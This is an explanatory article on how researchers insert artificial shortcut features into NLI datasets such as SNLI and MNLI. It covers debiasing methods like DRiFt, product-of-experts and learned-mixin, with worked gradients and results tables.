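# Debiasing language-understanding models against deliberately inserted shortcut features

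## What shortcuts are, and why researchers insert them

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels. The label is entailment if someone who accepts the premise should believe the hypothesis is true, contradiction if they should believe it is false, and neutral if the premise doesn't settle the question. Researchers use NLI to measure language understanding because the right label should depend on what both sentences mean. But models trained on large NLI datasets get part of their accuracy from features that happen to accompany the right label in the training data, such as the word "not" in contradictions, and they make mistakes when a feature stops accompanying the label. Such a feature is called a shortcut, and debiasing is any change to training meant to stop a model from depending on it. Since 2019, researchers have tested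 debiasing methods on shortcuts that they put into the data themselves.

Most of these experiments start from one of two English datasets. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, with 570,152 sentence pairs. They showed photo captions, without the photos, to about 2,500 workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. For each caption a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions gave an example for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

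- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

About a tenth of the pairs each received labels from four more workers. A pair got a final "gold" label if at least three of its five labels agreed, which happened for 98% of these pairs.

In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), Williams, Nangia and Bowman repeated the procedure on more varied text. Their corpus, MNLI, has 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including fiction, telephone conversations and government documents. Only five of the genres appear in the training set. The "matched" test examples come from those five and the "mismatched" ones from the other five. Researchers still use both corpora. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for example, evaluates large language models on them.

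### Clues that annotators left behind

People who write hundreds of hypotheses fall into habits that leave patterns in the text. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) called these patterns annotation artifacts in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. To measure how well the patterns predict the label, they trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only single words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it correctly labeled 67.0% of SNLI, 53.9% of matched MNLI and 52.3% of mismatched MNLI, while always guessing the most common label gets 34 or 35%.

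Workers tended to write an entailed hypothesis by making the caption vaguer, so "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" are clues to entailment. For a neutral hypothesis they added a detail or a purpose, using words such as "tall", "sad" and "because". For a contradiction they negated something or described a different activity, which makes "nobody" and "sleeping" clues. "Cat" is also a clue to contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Length is another clue, since neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to be longer than entailed ones. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the example in the workers' instructions prompted some of these patterns, since it contains "animals", "outdoors" and the purpose clause "to catch a stick". In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) later measured how often individual phrases appear with a given label. In the SNLI training set, 99.7%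 of hypotheses containing "Nobody" are contradictions, as are 85.2% of those mentioning "video games", even though that phrase, unlike "Nobody", has no connection in meaning to contradiction.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural classifier. It reached 69.0% accuracy on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI. Its largest relative gains over always guessing the most common label came on these two datasets, the only ones in the survey with hypotheses that people had written specifically for them. On three of the five datasets where people had only judged ready-made pairs, it did no better than guessing the most common label. Human authorship does not fully explain the results, because the classifier also scored 86.6% on a dataset that researchers had generated automatically from older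 annotations, where guessing the most common label scored 65.4%. The test is still a standard diagnostic, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) applies it with ELECTRA, a pretrained language model.

A high hypothesis-only score proves that the clues are available, but not that a model that sees both sentences relies on them. Finding out whether it does requires test data in which the clues mislead.

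He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, made that idea precise. They split an input x into two parts: g(x), which stands for what the sentences mean, and b(x), the superficial features. Assuming that the two parts are independent once the label y is fixed, the training distribution p factors as

p(x, y) = p(g(x) | y) · p(y | b(x)) · p(b(x)).

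Let q be the distribution at test time. The relationship between meaning and label stays the same, so p(g(x) | y) = q(g(x) | y). The superficial features are also as common as before, so p(b(x)) = q(b(x)), but the label depends on them differently, so p(y | b(x)) ≠ q(y | b(x)). For example, the word "not" appears just as often but no longer signals contradiction. A feature is therefore a shortcut only relative to some test distribution, and the training data alone can't show that it is one.

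Deleting the feature is seldom an option, because it can also determine the correct label. For example, the premise that three bikers stop in town contradicts the hypothesis that the bikers didn't stop in the town. The negation is a clue to the contradiction but also creates it, and without it the hypothesis becomes true. Deleting whole examples also causes a problem, as Gururangan and colleagues pointed out. If researchers remove every contradiction containing "no", the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a clue against contradiction.

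### Putting a shortcut in on purpose

Researchers don't know exactly how strong a natural shortcut is, and they can't remove it from a sentence to see what the model would have done without it. They avoid both problems by adding a shortcut of their own. For instance, He and colleagues placed a label word before each SNLI hypothesis. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) used a number instead: 0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. In one of its MNLI examples, the hypothesis "Jobs never held onto an idea for long" contradicts the premise. A 0 in front of the hypothesis matches the correct label, while changing it to a 1 points to entailment and leaves the rest of the example the same.

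The researcher sets the strength of such a shortcut, but the same number can mean different things in different papers. In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (2021), Dranker, He and Belinkov attached the correct token with probability p and otherwise one of the two wrong ones, so p is how often the token matches the label. In *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021), Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov also attached the correct token with probability p, but otherwise drew at random from all three. The random draw matches the label a third of the time, so the token matches it with probability p + (1 − p)/3, or about 87% at p = 0.8.

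The share of examples that carry the shortcut also matters, and Dranker and colleagues call this its prevalence. They put a token on every training example, whereas Utama and colleagues put their code on 30%. In their strongest setting, the code was correct for 90% of those examples, so 27% of the training set carried a helpful code, 3% a misleading one and 70% none.

Because researchers control the code, they can also build matched test sets. They can take one set of test sentences and make versions in which the codes behave as they did in training, are random, or are always wrong. Any difference in accuracy between the versions must come from the code, because nothing else differs. Utama and colleagues said they used an artificial feature so that they could compare helpful and misleading examples without other differences between the two sets affecting the results.

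The third advantage is that researchers can measure a ceiling by training the same model on the same sentences with the code randomised, which shows what the model can learn when the code is worthless. The design by He and colleagues includes this case, since at a cheating rate of zero their label word is random in training as well. Dranker and colleagues instead left the token out for their reference model, a version of BERT (a pretrained language model that most of these experiments use), which scored between 88.9% and 90.0% on all three versions of their test set.

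Suppose a code matches the correct label on 80% of training examples and one of the two wrong labels on the rest. A model that always follows the code will get 800 of 1,000 test examples right if the codes are assigned as in training. It will get about 333 right on a randomised test, where each code is drawn at random from the three, and none right on a reversed test, where every code is wrong. The table compares this model with two other hypothetical ones. One never uses the code and is right on 90% of examples. The other follows the code on a random half of the examples and is right on 90% of the rest.

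| Model | Codes as in training | Randomised test | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the code | 80% | 33% | 0% |
| Follows the code on half the examples | 85% | 62% | 45% |
| Never uses the code | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The three models have fairly similar scores in the first column. The reversed test separates them most, but a model that has learned to avoid whatever label the code names would do well on it, because avoiding that label rules out one of the three answers, always a wrong one. The randomised test exposes such a model, because the code is right a third of the time there and avoiding it lowers accuracy. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used a randomised test, Utama and colleagues a reversed one, and Dranker and colleagues both. Asael and colleagues measured reliance on the code as the gap between accuracy with codes as in training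 and accuracy with random codes. For the three models in the table, that gap is 47, 23 and 0 points.

A real model can use the code as a second source of evidence about the label, relying on it only when the sentences leave room for doubt. If the model can reach at most 90% from the sentences alone, it can still score higher when the codes behave as they did in training. Accuracy measured with a working shortcut is therefore inflated. If debiasing lowers such a model's in-distribution accuracy from 94% to 90%, the method has worked as intended.

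Clean accuracy is accuracy on the ordinary test examples of SNLI or MNLI, with no code added. If it falls, the model has become worse at the task people wanted it for. With an inserted shortcut, a paper can report clean accuracy separately from the model's reliance on the shortcut, because the two are measured on different test sets. With a natural shortcut, both are measured on the same test set, because the ordinary MNLI test set contains the same annotators' habits as the training set. When a debiased model loses two points on it, some of the loss may come from clues the model has rightly stopped using and some from worse inference, and researchers can't tell from the score how much each contributed.

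Inserting a code gives researchers control, but it also makes the shortcut easy to isolate. A code such as a number at the front of a sentence has a fixed position and no meaning, so removing it loses nothing. Natural shortcuts are numerous, individually fairly rare, and hard to separate from the meaning of the text. A method that stops a model from relying on an inserted code has passed a necessary test, but researchers still need to show that it works on natural shortcuts.

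### Test sets for natural shortcuts

For the real thing researchers have built separate test sets, each aimed at one kind of clue. The one that debiasing papers on NLI cite most is HANS, from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. It targets the habit of answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the words of the premise, and it covers three versions of the habit, each a special case of the one before:

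- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: the premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- Constituent: the premise entails any complete phrase in its grammatical structure. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

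McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 examples from each template, for a total of 30,000. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and a prediction of either neutral or contradiction counts as non-entailment. Chance accuracy is 50%, and a model that blindly follows the heuristics also scores 50%, because they give the right answer on half the examples. The four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI came close to doing this, with nearly perfect accuracy where the answer was entailment and mostly below 10% where it was not. BERT scored 39% on overlap examples in which the premise joins two people with "and", but 0% on those in which the hypothesis swaps the subject and object.

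The MNLI training set favors the lexical overlap heuristic. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that support it and 261 that contradict it, so it is right about 89% of the time where it applies. That is as strong as many inserted shortcuts, but the heuristic is far less prevalent, applying to only about 0.6% of the training set. HANS is an imperfect benchmark because its sentences come from templates and look little like MNLI's, and because scores on it vary between training runs of the same model.

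The hard subsets of SNLI and MNLI test whether models rely on clues in the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues ran their hypothesis-only classifier over the test sets and labelled every example it got wrong as hard and the rest as easy. Liu and colleagues built stricter subsets from a list of telltale phrases. In one of their hard examples, the premise describes a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm through a toilet seat ring, and the hypothesis describes a gentleman "with no chest hair" who "wrangles his way through a toilet seat". The gold label is entailment, even though "no" usually goes with contradiction and "his way" with neutral. For MNLI, *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) reports about 4,400 hard examples from each of the matched and mismatched development sets.

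Ordinary models do much worse on these subsets. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues tried on SNLI scored 93.4% on easy examples and 72.7% on hard ones. In Liu and colleagues' tests, BERT scored 80.3% on the same hard subset and 71.2% on their stricter one. It is uncertain how much of the drop is due to shortcuts, because the hard examples are different sentences and some may be difficult for other reasons. Asael and colleagues object to reading the hard score alone, because a model can raise it by improving overall while relying on the clues as much as before. They therefore also report the gap between scores on the full test set and the hard one.

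FEVER-Symmetric comes closest to the control that an inserted shortcut allows. FEVER is a dataset for fact verification, a task closely related to NLI. The model decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is insufficient to decide. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that BERT reached 61.7% accuracy from the claim alone, while always choosing the most common label would score 33.3%. Phrases such as "did not" were clues that a claim was refuted. To build a test without such clues, they took a claim and its evidence and wrote a second pair that states a contrary fact but has the same label. For example, if the first pair has a claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and evidence that he is English, he is American in both the claim and the evidence of the second pair. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs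 gives two more pairs, and in both of these the evidence refutes the claim.

Each claim now appears once with each label, so its words and phrases are paired equally often with both. In effect this is a randomised test for a natural shortcut. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary FEVER examples with these two labels to 58.3% on this test set, where guessing gets 50%. The set is small, at 956 pairs, and baselines vary between papers. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports 55.1% for BERT with standard training, while Utama and colleagues report 63.1%, so an improvement should be judged only against the baseline in the same paper.

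*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) applies the idea behind HANS to paraphrase identification, where a model decides whether two sentences mean the same. In a popular dataset of question pairs from the website Quora, only about 1,000 of the 400,000 pairs use exactly the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases. Training on Quora pairs therefore does little to teach a model that flights from New York to Florida are not flights from Florida to New York. Zhang and colleagues generated many more pairs with matching words in two ways. They swapped words within a sentence, keeping only results that a language model scored as natural, and they translated sentences into German and back to get rewordings that mostly keep the meaning. Five people then judged each pair. The full dataset has 108,463 pairs. In the part drawn from Quora, 31.3% are paraphrases, so a model that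 answers "paraphrase" whenever the words match would score about 31% there. BERT, trained on Quora pairs and over 90% accurate on them, scored 33%.

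## A label word placed before the hypothesis in SNLI

He and colleagues inserted a blatant shortcut by putting the name of a label and the word "and" in front of every SNLI hypothesis, so that "The pets are sitting on a couch" might become "contradiction and The pets are sitting on a couch". In the training set, they made the label word match the correct label with a probability they call the cheating rate, and otherwise drew it at random from the three labels. Because some random draws are correct, the label word is right on 73% of training examples at a cheating rate of 0.6 and on 93% at 0.9. In the test set, the label word is always random.

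The development set, the held-out examples that researchers use to choose settings, has label words inserted in the same way as the training set. A model that relies on the label word therefore scores well on the development set, and the problem appears only in the final test, as it would with an unnoticed natural shortcut.

He et al. tried three models. Decomposable attention, the simplest, compares the words of the two sentences and ignores their order. ESIM uses a recurrent network to read each sentence word by word, in order, and then compares the two. BERT is the only one pretrained as a whole model, although the other two start from pretrained word vectors.

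### Adding a frozen model's scores

Their debiasing method is DRiFt, short for "Debias by Residual Fitting". The residual is whatever a weak model fails to explain about the labels, and DRiFt trains the main model on that. It has three steps:

1. Train a bias-only model on an incomplete version of the input. Here it is a BERT classifier that reads the hypothesis, including the label word, but never the premise.
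2. Freeze the bias-only model and train the main model on the full input. For each example, add the frozen model's score for each label to the main model's score, and compute the loss from the sums.
3. Throw the bias-only model away and test the main model alone.

He and colleagues gave the bias-only model the whole hypothesis, even though they knew the label word was the shortcut and could have given it that word alone. They did this to imitate the usual situation, in which researchers suspect that something in the hypothesis gives the label away but can't identify it.

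Adding scores amounts to multiplying probabilities. Write s_k for the bias-only model's score for label k and m_k for the main model's. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so the bias-only model's probability b_k is proportional to exp(s_k), and the main model's probability p_k is proportional to exp(m_k). The combined probability c_k is proportional to exp(s_k + m_k), which equals exp(s_k) · exp(m_k), and therefore

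c_k = b_k · p_k / Σ_j b_j · p_j.

This is a product of experts, which multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* proposed the same method at the same time and justified it by assuming, as He and colleagues also did, that the shortcut and the rest of the example are independent given the label.

For an example whose true label is y, the training loss is the cross-entropy of the combined prediction:

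L = −log c_y = −log b_y − log p_y + log Σ_j b_j · p_j.

The term −log b_y is constant because the bias-only model is frozen. The term −log p_y is the ordinary loss from standard training. All the debiasing comes from the last term, which measures how much the two models' predictions overlap. It is small when the main model puts its probability on labels to which the bias-only model gives low probability, so it penalises the main model for duplicating the bias-only model's predictions.

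### What the main model learns from each example

The gradient of the loss shows how much each example changes the main model. Written with scores, the loss is

L = −(s_y + m_y) + log Σ_j exp(s_j + m_j).

Differentiating with respect to the main model's score for label k gives

∂L/∂m_k = c_k − t_k,

where t_k is 1 for the true label and 0 for the others. In standard training the same calculation gives p_k − t_k. The only change is that the combined probability replaces the main model's own. If the combination already gives the true label a probability close to 1, there is almost nothing left to learn from the example, even if the main model alone would have been unsure.

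The table compares three bias-only predictions for an example on which the main model gives the true label a probability of 0.5 and the other two labels 0.3 and 0.2. The true label comes first in every triple. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient, so a score goes up when its gradient is negative.

| Bias-only model | Combined probabilities | Loss | Gradient on the main model's scores |
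|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.05, +0.03, +0.02 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.69 | −0.50, +0.30, +0.20 |
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.08, 0.89, 0.03 | 2.50 | −0.92, +0.89, +0.03 |

In the top row, the products are 0.45, 0.015 and 0.01, so the true label's combined probability is 0.45/0.475, or about 0.95. Because the bias-only model already predicts the true label confidently, the main model gets about a tenth of the standard training gradient. In the middle row, the bias-only model gives all three labels equal probability, and the gradient is exactly the standard one. In the bottom row, the bias-only model confidently predicts a wrong label. The products are 0.025, 0.27 and 0.01, so the true label's combined probability is about 0.08 and the gradient is nearly twice the standard one.

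Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, derive the same gradient and point out that an example drops out of training if the bias-only model predicts it perfectly, and counts as usual if the bias-only model's prediction is uniform. *Learning from others' mistakes* adds that when the bias-only model is confidently wrong, the main model keeps receiving a large gradient even after it gets the example right, until it is confident enough to outweigh the mistake. For example, if the main model gives the true label 0.9, the bias-only model gives a wrong label 0.9, and both give 0.05 to each of their remaining labels, the combined probability of the true label is only 0.49. The gradient on that label's score is then about five times what standard training would give.

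Adding up the gradients over many examples explains why the main model should stop using the label word, even though it can still see it. Of 1,000 training examples that begin with "contradiction" at a cheating rate of 0.9, about 933 really are contradictions. Suppose the main model starts by giving each label a probability of one third. In standard training, each of the 933 contradictions then pushes the contradiction score up by 0.67, and each of the other 67 examples pushes it down by 0.33. The net push is about 600 upwards, so the model quickly learns to follow the word.

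With an added bias-only model that gives contradiction a probability of 0.933 whenever it sees the word, each of the 933 examples pushes the score up by only 0.067, for a total of about 62.5. Each of the 67 exceptions pushes it down by 0.933, which also totals about 62.5. The label word therefore produces no net push on the main model's score, leaving only the part of the gradient that varies with the meaning of the sentences.

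The cancellation depends on the bias-only model's confidence being accurate. If it gave contradiction 0.99 instead of 0.933, the exceptions would outweigh the other examples by about 57, and the main model would learn to avoid the label that the word names. If it gave only 0.8, the main model would still get a net push of about 133 towards following the word. In *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved that inaccurate confidence in the bias-only model can damage debiasing, and found that the bias-only models then in use estimated their own uncertainty poorly. When they corrected the probabilities before training the main model, out-of-distribution accuracy rose on both NLI and fact verification. Overconfidence is a particular risk when the bias-only model learns from the same examples as the main model, because the bias-only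 model may memorise some of them. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* considers this a small problem for very simple bias-only models, but He and colleagues used a full BERT here.

### Results at different cheating rates

With standard training, all three models stayed fairly accurate when the shortcut was weak. Their accuracy on the randomised test fell substantially once the cheating rate passed 0.6, and at 0.9 it was about 20 points lower than with training on random label words. BERT's accuracy fell slightly less than that of the other two, which He and colleagues tentatively attribute to its pretraining. With DRiFt, the largest loss was about 5 points.

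A loss of 20 points is large, but a model that always followed the label word would lose far more, scoring only 33% on this test. BERT gets about 91% on ordinary SNLI, so it would lose 20 points if it followed the word on roughly a third of the examples and judged the rest by their sentences. Standard training still taught the models a good deal of inference, even with a word that was right 93% of the time.

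DRiFt's models could have lost the 5 points without using the label word. To look for another cause, He and colleagues considered an ideal bias-only model. An example is cheatable if they deliberately set its label word to the correct label. The ideal model predicts the correct label with certainty on cheatable examples and assigns each label a probability of one third on the others. By the gradient formula, cheatable examples then contribute no gradient to the main model and the others contribute their usual gradient, so DRiFt is equivalent to deleting the cheatable examples and training normally on the rest.

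He and colleagues also ran this deletion as an experiment. It clearly beat standard training and also beat DRiFt with the hypothesis-only model, but its accuracy still fell at high cheating rates. It fell because too little data was left, not because of the label word, which is random in the remaining examples. SNLI has 549,367 training examples, and only about 55,000 remain after the deletion at a cheating rate of 0.9. The shortage of data probably also explains part of DRiFt's loss of accuracy.

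However, only someone who knows how the shortcut got into the data can train the ideal model, because only they can pick out the cheatable examples. A classifier that sees only the word "contradiction" gets the same input whether He and colleagues set the word to match the label, it matched by luck, or it didn't match, so it has to give the same probabilities in all three cases. Without knowledge of how the shortcut was inserted, the natural substitute is to delete every example on which the word is right. The word is then wrong on all of the roughly 37,000 remaining examples, so a model can still use it as a clue, now to rule out the label it names.

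At the opposite limit, a cheating rate of 1, every training example carries a correct label word, and all the methods do no better than guessing on the randomised test. In standard training, both the word and the sentences fit the labels, but the word is easier to learn, so the model relies on it. In DRiFt, the bias-only model predicts every training example perfectly, so the gradient is zero everywhere and the main model learns nothing. Deletion leaves an empty training set.

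Performance gets worse well before that limit. *Learning from others' mistakes* repeated the experiment with a product of experts on 20,000 MNLI examples, using number codes that stood for either the correct label or one of the two wrong ones. The product of experts performed better than standard training once the code was correct on 60% or more of the examples, but its performance also declined as that share approached 100%. At 90%, only 2,000 examples contradict the code, and the main model has to learn mostly from those.

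He and colleagues concluded that when a shortcut is present at full strength on every example, debiasing needs more information, such as new or augmented data. The extra data need not have labels. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) altered MNLI and two image datasets so that a shortcut always matched the label in training, then used unlabelled examples from the target data, where the shortcut does not always match the label. The method learns a small set of different classifiers and then chooses one. This is consistent with He and colleagues' conclusion, because the unlabelled examples supply information that the training set lacks.

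### The cost on ordinary SNLI

Even at a cheating rate of zero, DRiFt has lower accuracy than standard training. There is no inserted shortcut to unlearn at that rate, so the difference must come from other things the bias-only model has learned. A hypothesis-only BERT gets 61.8% on SNLI, partly from the annotators' habits and partly from words that help determine the right label. DRiFt doesn't distinguish between the two. It gives the main model little training signal for whatever the bias-only model predicts well, and the bias-only model isn't used at test time to make up for this.

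He et al. measured this drawback on SNLI without adding label words. Besides the hypothesis-only model, they tried two bias-only models that see both sentences. One is a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in each sentence but ignores their order, and scores 81.2%. The other scores 76.7% using hand-chosen features, including which words the sentences share, whether there is a negation, and the difference in length. For comparison, they also deleted every training example that a bias-only model predicted correctly and trained normally on the rest.

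| Training method | BERT | ESIM | Decomposable attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90.8% | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| DRiFt, hypothesis-only | 89.8% | 86.3% | 83.9% |
| DRiFt, hand-chosen features | 86.5% | 79.2% | 75.0% |
| DRiFt, bag-of-words | 84.7% | 62.3% | 62.6% |
| Deletion, hypothesis-only | 71.2% | 70.3% | 67.0% |
| Deletion, hand-chosen features | 46.3% | 38.1% | 37.2% |
| Deletion, bag-of-words | 35.8% | 22.2% | 27.1% |

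With the hypothesis-only model, BERT loses one point under DRiFt. With the bag-of-words model, it loses six, and the two smaller models lose more than 20. The words in two sentences are strong evidence of how the sentences relate, so the bag-of-words model can do much of the task. Decomposable attention ignores word order and has little else to learn from, while BERT can find other evidence and so loses less. A stronger bias-only model can cause much larger losses. In an MNLI experiment in *Learning from others' mistakes*, a BERT trained against a smaller BERT with 41 million parameters scored 28% on ordinary examples.

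Deletion lowers accuracy far more. A hypothesis-only model is right on about 60% of examples, so deleting those examples removes more than half the training data, and BERT drops to 71.2%. After deletion with the bag-of-words model, ESIM scores 22.2%, well below the 34% it would get by always choosing the most common label. Lack of data alone would not push a model below that level. In the remaining examples, the obvious reading of the words gives the wrong label, so a model trained only on them learns to reject the label the words suggest. DRiFt avoids this by keeping the easy examples in the loss, where the bias-only model accounts for them.

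Deleting the cheatable examples worked well with the label word, but deleting the easy examples of ordinary SNLI did not. One reason is that the label word has nothing to do with the meaning of the sentences. In a later talk, *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (2022), He He, who led the DRiFt work, divided shortcuts into irrelevant ones, which can change without affecting the right answer, and necessary ones, such as "not", which help determine it. The talk describes an MNLI experiment with an irrelevant feature (two exclamation marks inserted after neutral examples) and a necessary one (natural word overlap). The researchers thinned the training data until the feature no longer predicted the label, then tested on examples without the feature. For an irrelevant feature such as the exclamation marks, removing the correlation is enough to let a model learn the real task. With word overlap,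 accuracy still depended on whether the feature was present, because examples with low overlap require kinds of inference that a model trained on high overlap has hardly seen.

The choice between subtracting a shortcut and deleting the examples that carry it has since come up in training chatbots. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, study models trained on pairs of responses, one marked as better. One of their methods adds a term to the loss for how far an unwanted trait already explains the preference, so that training does less to teach the model that trait. This is the DRiFt idea with the trait in place of the label word. Another method removes the examples or individual tokens that the trait explains. The researchers planted traits such as overconfidence and formality in 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model. Both approaches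 reduced the traits, but removing tokens was less reliable for traits spread throughout a response.

On SNLI itself, the more recent *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* reports almost no loss of accuracy, with 89.1% against 89.3% for standard training. Its method gives each example less weight the more confident the hypothesis-only model is, whether or not that model is right. Despite the title, this is not a product of experts, because examples that the hypothesis-only model gets confidently wrong count for less, whereas in a product of experts they produce the largest gradients.

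Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did multiply their main model's predictions by those of a hypothesis-only model on SNLI. Unlike He and colleagues, they trained the two models at the same time, and they kept the hypothesis-only model's loss from changing any parts the models share. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 90.1% on the ordinary test set and rose from 80.5% to 82.2% on the hard subset, where clues in the hypothesis are misleading. InferSent, an older and weaker model, gained 4.8 points on the hard subset but lost 3.9 on the ordinary test set.

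## Three kinds of inserted token in MNLI

The label word that He and colleagues inserted matches the correct label on most examples, and nothing else in the sentence shows when it is correct. A shortcut can also rule out an answer, or be reliable only in certain contexts. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer built a version of MNLI for each of these three cases and compared four debiasing methods on them.

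Every hypothesis in the three versions starts with a code: 0 for entailment, 1 for contradiction and 2 for neutral. The versions differ in how the code relates to the correct label. For example, "Jobs never held onto an idea for long" contradicts its premise, so its correct code is 1.

- Indicator: the code matches the label on 80% of training examples. The hypothesis usually becomes "1 Jobs never held onto an idea for long".
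- Excluder: the code matches the label on only 3% of examples. The hypothesis almost always starts with 0 or 2, so a model can use the code to rule out one label.
- Dependent: a second token, at the end of the hypothesis, acts as a flag. On 80% of examples the flag is 0 and the code matches the label with 90% probability. On the other 20% the flag is 1 and the code is random. A model should therefore trust the code in "1 Jobs never held onto an idea for long 0" but not in the same sentence ending in 1.

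The bias-only model receives only the code. If it learns the training frequencies exactly, it gives the label named by the code a probability of 0.8 on Indicator and 0.03 on Excluder, and splits the remainder between the other two labels. On Dependent it doesn't receive the flag, so the probability it gives that label is the overall rate at which the code is right, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.79.

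The main model is a recurrent network similar to ESIM. Clark and colleagues tested it on the matched development set of MNLI, once with codes inserted as in training and once with random codes. To get an upper bound on accuracy, they trained the same network with random codes, and it scored about 78.9%. It scores 78.7% on MNLI without inserted tokens, so a meaningless code does not lower accuracy by itself.

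### Four ways to use the bias-only model

As before, b_k is the probability that the bias-only model gives to label k, p_k is the main model's, and y is the true label.

Example reweighting leaves the two models' predictions separate. It multiplies each example's ordinary loss by the probability that the bias-only model gives to the wrong labels:

L = −(1 − b_y) · log p_y.

An example that the code gives away counts for little, and one on which the code misleads counts for nearly its full weight.

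The bias product is the product of experts that He and colleagues also used. Its combined prediction c_k is again proportional to p_k · b_k. Clark and colleagues justify it with a short derivation. Split the input x into the shortcut x_b and everything else, x_r. Bayes' rule, applied with x_r held fixed, gives

P(y | x_b, x_r) ∝ P(y | x_r) · P(x_b | y, x_r).

Now assume that the shortcut and the rest are independent given the label. Once the label is known, the rest of the example then carries no further information about the code, so P(x_b | y, x_r) = P(x_b | y). A second use of Bayes' rule turns this into P(y | x_b) · P(x_b) / P(y). Since P(x_b) is the same for every label, it drops out, leaving

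P(y | x) ∝ P(y | x_r) · P(y | x_b) / P(y).

The labels in MNLI are about equally common, so P(y) drops out too, and the best prediction from the whole input is the product of a prediction from the shortcut and a prediction from everything else. If the bias-only model provides the shortcut prediction and training fits the product to the labels, the main model has to provide the other prediction, which is the one researchers want.

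Suppose the code in an Indicator example points to entailment, and the probabilities from the sentences alone are 0.3 for entailment, 0.6 for contradiction and 0.1 for neutral. Multiplying these by 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gives 0.24, 0.06 and 0.01, which rescale to 0.77, 0.19 and 0.03. Entailment is the most likely label in the training data, but the combined prediction matches the rescaled probabilities only if the main model's own prediction favours contradiction.

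The third method, learned-mixin, lets the main model decide how much the bias-only model should count on each example:

c_k ∝ p_k · b_k^g(x), with g(x) = log(1 + exp(w · h)).

Here h is the main model's last hidden layer for the example and w is a vector learned in training. The form of g keeps it positive, because a negative value would reverse the bias-only model's preferences. When g = 1, the method is the same as the bias product, and as g approaches 0, the bias-only model's effect fades to zero.

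This freedom creates a new problem, since the main model can learn the shortcut itself and set g close to 0 everywhere. Training then amounts to standard training. The fourth method, learned-mixin with an entropy penalty, adds a term to the loss to discourage this:

R = λ · H(q), where q_k ∝ b_k^g(x) and H(q) = −Σ_k q_k · log q_k.

The entropy H measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the labels. With an Indicator code, H is 1.10 at g = 0, where all three labels are equally likely, and falls to 0.64 at g = 1 and 0.16 at g = 2. Minimising the loss therefore pushes g upwards, and the constant λ controls the strength of this push.

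### How much accuracy each method recovers

For each version the table gives accuracy with random codes first and then with codes as in training.

| Version and test codes | Standard training | Example reweighting | Bias product | Learned-mixin | Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | Ceiling (random codes in training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, random | 69.36 | 75.44 | 76.27 | 76.29 | 76.77 | 78.94 |
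| Indicator, as trained | 86.49 | 82.74 | 81.32 | 81.35 | 77.65 | 78.94 |
| Excluder, random | 68.06 | 70.36 | 77.33 | 77.80 | 77.90 | 78.94 |
| Excluder, as trained | 83.56 | 83.29 | 80.41 | 78.86 | 78.57 | 78.94 |
| Dependent, random | 63.23 | 69.81 | 71.85 | 75.75 | 75.79 | 78.86 |
| Dependent, as trained | 87.90 | 85.50 | 84.98 | 77.70 | 76.65 | 78.86 |

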